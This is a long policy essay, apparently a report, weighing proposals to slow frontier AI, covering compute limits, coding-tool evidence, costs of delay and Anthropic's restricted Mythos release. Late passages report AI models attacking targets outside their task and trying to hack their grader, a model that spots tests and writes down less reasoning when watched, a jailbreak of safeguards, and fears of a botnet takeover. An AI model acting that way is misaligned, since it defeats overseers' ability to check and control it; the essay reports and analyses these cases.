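The gap between the limit and actual growth has widened since. The post put actual growth at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. *Trends in AI*, updated by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, puts the average for frontier language models since 2020 at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or fivefold.

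| | Under the limit | At the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in one year | 1.58-fold | 5-fold |
| Time to double | 18 months | 5.2 months |
| Time to grow tenfold | 5 years | 17 months |
| Growth in five years | 10-fold | 3,125-fold |

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly 80 times the limit for 2026, and the schedule would not have allowed it until mid-2035. Anyone proposing the limit today would have to choose a later starting point or ask developers to stop for most of a decade.

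The limit would also nearly freeze training budgets. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much computing power each year. A developer could reach the limit by spending only about 6% more each year (1.58 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.06), whereas the cost of frontier training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year. Chipmakers are expanding total computing power much faster than the limit, which creates a risk of overhang.

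The post compares the limit to the 2°C climate target, which gave governments a common goal before they agreed on how to reach it. For the same reason, it leaves out a policy and a single justification, which makes the limit easier to agree to but harder to defend. The post notes that training runs grew at about this rate before AlexNet. However, nobody has shown that the economy can absorb growth of 58% a year but not, say, 200%. One commenter questioned allowing fixed yearly growth at all, and preferred to stop until researchers understood the systems better.

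Measurement would be another problem. The post proposes counting better methods as well as computing power, so if a new technique halved the computing power needed to train a model, a run using it would count double. Otherwise developers could get around the limit by improving their methods. But someone would have to decide how much each technique was worth, and developers would have a strong reason to keep their best ones secret.

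The writer chose 2022 as the starting date because a limit that began on the day of agreement would reward developers for stalling. A critic pointed out that everyone except OpenAI would then have to accept second place until 2029. The writer answered that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had let existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The critic replied that those powers could threaten countries that refused to cooperate, which OpenAI could not do.

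### What faster coding has produced

Programmers adopted AI early and do much of their work in public, so software is a good place to look for unused value. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who started using an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, because many supposed non-users in the same year could have been using AI privately.

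The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone. With all three, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to a program), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions that other people can use).

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains between writing code and publishing it, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They fitted a simple model to the results for autocomplete. Suppose a tool multiplies the output of one stage by *x*, while people put the same effort into the next stage. The model implies that output at the next stage grows by a factor of

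(0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If *x* is 2, the next stage produces 1.43 times as much, and if *x* is infinite, only 1.59 times as much, because people cannot keep up. The model has five such steps between a line of code and a release, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about a tenth. This is close to the increase the researchers measured for autocomplete.

This looks like good evidence for the harvest argument. If reviewers are the bottleneck, a model that writes code even faster will add little, and software teams would gain more from reorganising how they check and publish code.

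But agents, a newer kind of tool, wrote code faster and also took over some of the later work. Those that worked alongside developers raised releases by 20%, twice as much as autocomplete did. Demirer and colleagues also followed people who started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its launch in 2025. The gain in their commits fell and then levelled off while they used the first two models, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers conclude that better models, more than practice, drove the later gains.

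That result counts against the view that users mainly need time with the tools they have. These developers had months of practice, which seems to have helped them less than a new model did. But the test covered less than a year and counted commits rather than releases. It also followed individuals, who can change their habits in a week, while a bank might need years to change how it approves software.

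The evidence on customers is more discouraging for both views. Developers were adding 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month to Apple's App Store before 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet total use of each month's new apps did not rise, and the share that attracted fewer than ten ratings in three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be poor, people may not be finding them, or people may already have enough apps. In the last case, neither a pause nor a better model will create much value in apps.

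The 30% figure may understate what AI has done for software. Quartz (2026) notes that the study leaves out companies' internal programs and that code written today may not reach users for months. Quartz also describes a trial by METR, a non-profit research group, in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR later saw signs of a speedup with newer tools but considered the evidence unreliable.

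On balance, the premise that existing models hold unused value is true but weaker than the harvest metaphor suggests. Some of that value depends on people changing how they work, but much of it became available only because developers kept building. If developers had stopped at GPT-4, programmers would probably have had something closer to autocomplete than to today's agents, and mathematicians would not have had the AI proofs of 2026. The premise also gets stronger as models improve, because a pause starting now would leave society with far more to use than one starting in March 2023.

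### What delay would cost

Kelsey Piper supports slowing down, but her *The costs of caution* (2023) gives a sympathetic account of the case against delay. She was responding to Josh Cason, who had asked on Twitter what a moratorium would mean for terminally ill people who hoped AI would speed up medical research.

About 150,000 people die each day, and Piper thinks sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of these deaths. If AI could do the jobs of the world's tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, there might be the equivalent of hundreds of millions of them, and a cure for cancer that would otherwise arrive in 2200 might come within years. Piper had grandparents in their nineties and thought faster AI might be their best chance of living much longer, but still wanted to go slowly because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seemed too high.

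As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would end all deaths from disease and ageing, and a six-month pause would delay this by six months. About 27 million people, or a third of one per cent of everyone alive, would die during the delay. Counting only people alive today, the pause would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than a third of a percentage point, for example from 10% to 9.6%. A ten-year summer would have to reduce that chance by almost seven percentage points.

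The assumptions make delay look more harmful than it would be. A reader of Piper's essay pointed out that scientists designed the COVID-19 vaccines very quickly, and most of the wait was for trials, manufacturing and distribution. Another replied that slow trials would hardly matter if AI brought a cure forward from 2200 to 2040. A third asked why companies that owned such AI would help the poor, who already die of diseases that medicine can cure.

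Some readers thought society could slow down language models while letting medical AI continue. If the two were separate, society would lose much less by slowing down. But one of these readers conceded that a language model might eventually automate medical research, and another feared that an AI as good at viral genomes as GPT-4 was at language would itself threaten civilisation.

Yudkowsky's side rejects the trade altogether. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book he co-wrote, argues that rushing would kill the same patients it was supposed to save, while ordinary medical research could continue during a delay. That argument is decisive if disaster is nearly certain, but if the risk is 10%, the answer depends on how much safer the extra time would make AI.

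A commenter under *AI Summer Harvest* thought that most alignment research from before the rise of deep learning had turned out to be useless, and that research done during a pause might also prove useless if later systems worked differently. Some dangers may also appear only in models larger than a pause would allow. Another commenter worried that people would stop listening to warnings if nothing dramatic happened during the pause.

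The economic cost is just as hard to estimate. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies. The comparison fits a ban on AI better than it fits the 2023 letter, which would have let people keep adopting existing AI while developers paused training more powerful systems.

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) asks when a society should accept some risk of extinction in return for faster growth. Stanford GSB's account of his model gives an optimistic case in which AI raises growth to 10% a year. If growth would otherwise be 2%, roughly the long-run American rate per person, each year of delay would leave later incomes about 7% lower than without the delay. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a much more cautious forecast. If AI raised growth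 only from 2% to 2.5%, a year's delay would lower later incomes by about half a per cent.

The size of both the loss and the danger thus depends on how powerful one expects AI to become. Piper complained about advocates of caution who asked why anyone would risk the world for "trivial toys", since both the hopes and the fears are based on the assumption that chatbots are an early step towards something far more capable.

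The harvest argument is open to a version of this complaint. Its supporters say that stronger models would bring little benefit for years, yet many of them want a pause because stronger models could be catastrophic. The two claims are compatible if the benefits depend on adoption by thousands of slow organisations, since an escaped model or one person with a dangerous recipe could cause harm without it. But the same reasoning implies that some benefits could also come quickly where a single laboratory can produce them, most obviously new drugs and proofs.

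### Why the companies did not stop

Some people who shared the signatories' worries objected to the letter. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, thought a pause made no sense because the research would then happen in China. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause a collective action problem and thought the organisers had probably meant to start a conversation. Fortune (2023) reported both views, and that Musk, who signed the letter, had not expected anyone to agree to the pause.

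Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian six months later that he had not expected the companies to stop. He said many of their leaders had privately wanted a pause, but "no company can pause alone" while its rivals continue. His account is plausible, but it rests on private conversations, and executives talking to a campaigner have an obvious reason to blame their competitors. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter came out, which fits both Tegmark's account and the possibility that executives were making excuses.

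Unlike the biologists of 1974, most of the 31,810 people who signed in 2023 were asking someone else to stop.

Tegmark still considered the letter a success because it had made fear of AI respectable. He pointed to hearings in the US Senate and to the international safety summit that Britain was about to host. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement comparing the risks of AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) agreed that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be gradually winning over the public. The letter probably helped, but ChatGPT was also giving people reasons to worry, and nobody can say how much opinion would have changed without the letter.

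By September 2023 Tegmark wanted developers to stop making more powerful models until those models could meet agreed safety standards, rather than for six months. He expected that agreement on the standards would "naturally cause the pause". His proposal gave the summer a condition for ending, which the letter had lacked, but it also required competing companies, or their governments, to agree on standards strict enough to stop them.

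## Whether extra time lets society adapt: the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Many people want to slow AI because they think it changes faster than society can adjust. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he signed the 2023 letter partly because societies need time to adapt and laws take time to pass. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly complains that Congress can take several years to act while AI models go from toys to expert-level systems.

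According to the adaptation argument, the harm AI does depends on the gap between what it can do and what institutions are ready for. Slower change therefore reduces the harm if people use the time to prepare.

Suppose a model that can break into hospital computers will arrive in 12 months, and hospitals need 24 months to secure their systems. If they start now, they will be exposed for 12 months, and a six-month delay in the model's arrival would reduce that to six months. But if they start only when the model appears, they will be exposed for 24 months with or without the delay. Whether a delay helps therefore depends on what makes people start preparing, as well as on how long they need.

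### Learning about a danger before adopting a technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every industry using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. The economists give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even if they clearly harmed learning. They also assume that a more capable technology does more damage.

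Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will, so it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting where the damage would be smallest. If the two technologies suit an industry equally well, it should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the output from the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss, which is the product of the remaining chance that a disaster is coming (μ), the yearly rate at which it would arrive (λ), the chance that the industry could not switch back (η) and the value of what the industry would then lose. That value depends on the damage as a multiple of output (δ), the growth rates of the two technologies (g_N and g_O) and the rate at which society discounts the future (ρ).

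In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the two technologies start out equally good, but the old one improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. The chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the industries using the new technology would be unable to stop using it. The discount rate is 4%.

In the safest industries, the damage would only cancel out the new technology's output (δ = 1), so the last term disappears. These industries should switch once the new technology's percentage lead over the old one exceeds 1.25μ, since (0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02) = 1.25.

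| Year | Lead of the new technology | Remaining chance of a disaster | Lead needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 13.2% | 16.5% |
| 18 | 11.4% | 9.2% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 12.7% | 8.4% | 10.5% |

The safest industries should therefore wait just over 18 years. The most dangerous ones, where the damage would be five times output, should wait about 43 years.

If the new technology improved by 3.8% a year instead, the safest industries should switch after about nine years, but full adoption should take almost 60. A faster-improving technology would do more damage in a disaster. It would also make the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay would matter relatively little.

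Without regulation, companies switch too early because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or banning it in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. Such rules can have drawbacks that their model leaves out. Gans (2024), who studies the same problem, cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

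The exact number of years means little, because nobody knows the inputs. A more serious problem is that people in the model learn about the danger equally quickly whether or not anybody uses the technology. In the example, the chance of a disaster falls by more than half before a single industry has switched. That might be realistic for a danger that researchers can find in a laboratory, but not for one that appears only when millions of people use a product. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might speed up learning, which would be a reason to try the technology in a few industries first.

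### Slowing automation for workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models workers whose jobs machines take over. These workers can move to an occupation that machines cannot do, but moving is slow. Some are unemployed or retraining for a time, and their old skills are worth less in the new job. The workers expect their incomes to recover but cannot borrow enough to live on until then.

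For example, suppose a worker can spend $30,000 a year while retraining and $45,000 a year afterwards, and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. A dollar during retraining is then worth 1.5 times as much to the worker as a dollar later. The worker would willingly borrow a dollar now and repay $1.30 later, but no bank offers that loan. The employer discounts future profits at an ordinary interest rate, so it automates without accounting for the worker's greater need for money during retraining. Slower automation gives the worker more income during retraining and less afterwards, so even a government that did not care about inequality would have a reason to intervene.

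Beraja and Zorzi fitted a more detailed version to the American economy. The best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, half of the eventual automation takes 22 years instead of 16. If automation follows a simple exponential curve, it is 27% complete after ten years with the tax and 35% without it.

The displaced workers' gain is equivalent to a 0.80% increase in their consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. This modest benefit depends on the displaced workers having other jobs to move into. If AI eventually did most office work, a clerk who spent the extra years retraining as a bookkeeper would be no better off.

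Governments could also give displaced workers money. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that paying the average displaced worker about $20,000 would help as much as the tax, but it would cost far more in total than the United States now spends on a similar programme. Amodei proposes slowing job losses by other means, such as tax incentives for employers who keep their staff and insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job.

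Both models are about slower adoption, whereas supporters of a long AI summer want slower development and are happy for people to adopt the AI that already exists. A company that replaced its clerks with today's AI would hurt those clerks just as much during a pause in training. The models show that extra time can be valuable, but they do not directly support a long AI summer.

### From GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

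Staged release slows access to a finished model. The best-known precedent is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company at first published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading or abusive text. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, so it is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm.

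Claude Mythos Preview was more obviously dangerous because it was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can use, and at writing exploits, the programs or inputs that take advantage of them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to more than 40 organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

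The restricted release was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar model. In IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026), Ed Skoudis, who runs a security-testing company, welcomed this chance to "drain the swamp of vulnerabilities". Nick Reese of New York University worried that Anthropic was building a database of flaws that hostile governments would want to steal.

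### How long a head start the model offered

A restricted release gives society time to adapt only until someone else offers an equally capable model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June, combined the results of about 15 tests, most of which measured how well models write exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend.

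Not everyone saw such a large lead. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that a security version of GPT-5.5 seemed just as good as Mythos in outside tests. Epoch AI explained similar claims about the ordinary GPT-5.5 by noting that some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, while others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. Anthropic probably did have a lead in writing exploits, but of months rather than years.

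It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in model credits, and Epoch AI thinks older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. People had already used other AI tools to check curl, a widely used data-transfer program. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms.

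If older models could have found most of these flaws, defenders needed a reason and money to look for them more than they needed access to a restricted model. Anthropic's warning and credits may therefore have helped as much as early access did.

### What defenders did in nine weeks

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview but with safeguards. Anthropic explained at the launch that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead on some topics.

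Some defenders had used the nine weeks well. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

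Progress was slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Much of the internet depends on it, but its maintainers are often volunteers. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and users then had to install the new version.

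Nine weeks is also short by the industry's standards. People who find a vulnerability usually keep the details secret for 90 days so that the maintainers can fix it. If a partner found a flaw on 7 April, those 90 days ended on 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5 came out.

In the May update, Anthropic had said it would release such a model once it had much stronger safeguards, and had set no target for the number of repairs. So the interval gave defenders a head start, but the public release date depended on Anthropic's own preparations.

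The safeguards were in dispute within days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and the company responded by switching both off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials seemed to have learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round the safeguards. It said the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. But it expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that worked much more widely.

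Anthropic restored Fable 5 at the end of June. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the company promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release. The suspension had also taken Mythos 5 away from defenders, until the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use it. Delaying a model can therefore slow defenders as well as attackers.

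### The repairs by November

By November, AI was finding possible flaws in open-source software much faster than people could deal with them. The security company VulnCheck criticised the programme in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 vulnerabilities as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers that were not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of what Anthropic had reported.

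Anthropic's own dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) lists 629 repairs out of 5,087 reports, or about 12%. *Glasswing*, a German analysis (Cornelißen, 2026), explains that the 217 are findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered the report. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products.

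VulnCheck also pointed out that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September. Anthropic's wider count kept rising, according to the September figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), though the ledger alone makes it look as though repairs had nearly stopped.

| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
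| Reported to maintainers (ledger) | 2,298 | 5,083 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Repaired, by Anthropic's wider count | 421 | 629 |

On the wider count, maintainers repaired about 26 flaws a week. At that rate, they would need more than three years to deal with the other 4,458 reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of those reports are mistaken or unimportant, so the real backlog is smaller. Even so, a few more months of restricted access would not have cleared it.

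People also have to check whether each flaw is real. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and confirmed 94% of them. Anthropic sent another 3,225 to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. That speeds up reporting but leaves volunteers to sort out the errors. Of 34 later reports about curl, its maintainers decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones, and they had not yet assessed the other nine. Claude also tends to overstate how serious flaws are. Among flaws that both had rated, it rated 91.5% as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

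Cornelißen's website runs a much smaller AI search that checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 problems it reported. This suggests they respond better to fewer, more reliable reports, although these projects may also have been easier to work with.

VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, thinks the danger was overstated, because attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic. That may be right, but the number would also be low if the head start had worked, since attackers get little use out of a flaw that people have already repaired.

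Project Glasswing's best evidence that extra time helps society adapt comes from companies such as Mozilla, which had paid staff and controlled their own code. Volunteer projects had too few people to make much use of the time. Money to hire people who can check and repair code would probably help them more than a longer delay.

### Preparing for systems that people have not met

The main objection to slow release is that people adapt only to systems they encounter. If a developer kept its models secret for three years while training better ones, the public would eventually face three years of progress at once. Schools, courts and employers would have had no practice with the intermediate models, so they could be less prepared than if the developer had released each one when it was ready.

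Supporters of caution have provided some of the evidence for this objection. Bengio wrote that he probably would not have signed the 2023 letter a year earlier, because the acceleration in AI had surprised him. Amodei recalls that policymakers were hard to persuade while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer product, and that even willing ones could not have known which rules to write. He thinks Mythos Preview made the risks undeniable. He also wants people to try AI in as many ways as possible so that society discovers new kinds of jobs.

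But people can begin to prepare for a model they cannot use. Within days of the Mythos announcement, German banks were consulting authorities and security experts about it, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Companies and governments soon asked for access to see what attackers might do. Restricting the model while publishing evidence of its abilities therefore avoided part of the problem, though a small company outside the programme could read the warning but not use the model to test its own code.

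Restricted release suits dangers that experts can demonstrate. Fifty companies can show that a model breaks into computers, but they cannot find out how it will affect ten million schoolchildren. Society may learn more about effects like those from a gradual public release than from a long private trial, provided people can still reverse the release if it goes badly.

A pause in training partly avoids the objection, because people would keep using and learning from the models they already have. But they would not learn much about abilities that only a later model will have. A school that spent a five-year pause adapting to chatbots might be ready for a better chatbot but not for an AI agent that could complete a pupil's entire course.

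### If adoption is slow anyway

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that society needs a special slowdown to adapt. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They argue that organisations change slowly and are especially cautious where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine. In their view, most of society will have years to adjust even if laboratories produce better models every few months.

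They would rather make society more resilient, for instance by strengthening defences and institutions, than restrict who can have powerful models. They argue that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and fail once somebody else builds or leaks a similar model.

The low rates of AI use in the Census Bureau's business survey support their view of adoption. If office jobs disappear over 30 years, most workers can retire or retrain, and Beraja and Zorzi's tax would have less to correct. Slow adoption also gives regulators time to learn from the first companies to use a tool.

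Cyberattacks are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. An attacker needs only one capable model and one unpatched computer, while defenders need thousands of maintainers to write patches and millions of users to install them. The slow spread of new technology protects people from sudden job losses, but patches also spread slowly, so people stay exposed to attacks for longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that Project Glasswing mostly did what they recommend, since it paid for better defences. Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several tests, had not caused a catastrophe. A general slowdown in training would be a very broad response to this kind of danger if governments could pay for faster repairs instead.

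### Measuring adaptation in young people's jobs

It is much harder to tell whether workers are adapting to AI than to count software repairs. Young people looking for their first jobs are a natural group to study because AI can often do the simple tasks that companies used to give beginners. The 2026 studies have conflicting findings about what is happening to them.

In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November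 report by Head Topics. Hiring of young people in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These results do not necessarily contradict each other. A company can hire fewer beginners for years without shrinking if fewer of its older staff leave. The three countries also have different labour laws and economic conditions. The Canadian result shows that a researcher who looked only at exposed jobs might mistake a general decline in youth hiring for an effect of AI.

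A relative gap can also arise in more than one way. If employment in both groups started at 100, a 19% gap could mean that the exposed group fell to 81 while the other stayed at 100, or that the exposed group stayed at 100 while the other grew to about 123. The first would be much worse for young programmers than the second.

Even a clear fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations would not show whether they were failing to adapt. If a 23-year-old who would have become a programmer trains as a nurse instead, employment in programming falls by one, just as it would if they were unemployed. If the nurse earns a good wage and likes the work, the fall is a sign of successful adaptation.

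To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow individuals for several years and record how long they were out of work, what they earned afterwards and whether they could borrow in the meantime. They would also need to compare places where AI spread at different speeds for reasons unrelated to the local job market. Without that comparison, they could not tell how many people extra time would have helped, even if they had complete career records.

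## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and whether a slowdown could hold

In 2026, employees and chief executives of the leading AI companies began asking for slower development, and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own work. No law or agreement stopped their rivals from continuing.

### The July letter and the September essay

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and the signatories feared that AI would then improve faster than people could learn to control it.

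The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but their agreement was limited. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

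In early September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down, perhaps together with other laboratories, and that some might refuse, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on safety standards.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September and gave two reasons for it. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their stronger successors. He thought this had begun across the industry and had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models had worked as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of models could take over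 the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

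The second step would need an exemption from antitrust law, which generally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. The third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Including a full pause is surprising, since Amodei calls a pause undesirable. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

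Amodei's main rivals supported him within two days. Altman promised to give evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk agreed with the call to slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*).

### How Washington and Beijing responded

President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China also dismissed the proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper's accusation had some basis, because Amodei's plan also included tighter controls on the chips China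 could buy.

Both governments have since done more than these remarks suggest. In a note to his November essay, Amodei welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. He also wrote that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" (Catherine Thorbecke, "The AI arms race has a new front", December), but he gave no details. Neither government has agreed to slow its own developers.

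### Five principles and a proposed ban

Amodei's November essay outlines a possible American law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) sets out its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
2. **Testing:** government agencies or licensed outsiders test the most advanced models.
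3. **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement:** a more capable new model may not help to improve future models for 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing:** the government can block a model's training or use if its abilities pass certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

These federal rules would be a minimum, and states could set stricter ones. A company that followed the federal rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

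The fifth principle comes closest to a general slowdown, but it does not set a speed, so development could move quickly if safeguards improved quickly. The 2023 proposal instead set a fixed limit on the growth of training runs, 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and included no test of safety.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a much stricter bill in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the country had comprehensive federal rules. Sanders compared the AI race to driving towards a cliff, where the driver has to brake, not just ease off, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

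The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. If so, it goes further than a long AI summer, in which people would keep using today's systems. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That is closer to Amodei's position, since both men want to prevent AI from building its successors without people. However, Amodei would let AI do much of that work after a wait.

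### What the companies did

OpenAI was the first to slow down. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the models it planned to release. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI used the pause to secure its research systems and monitor them more widely, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold, reportedly until at least mid-September. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety work.

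The pause did not settle whether OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was safe. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, but the company released it.

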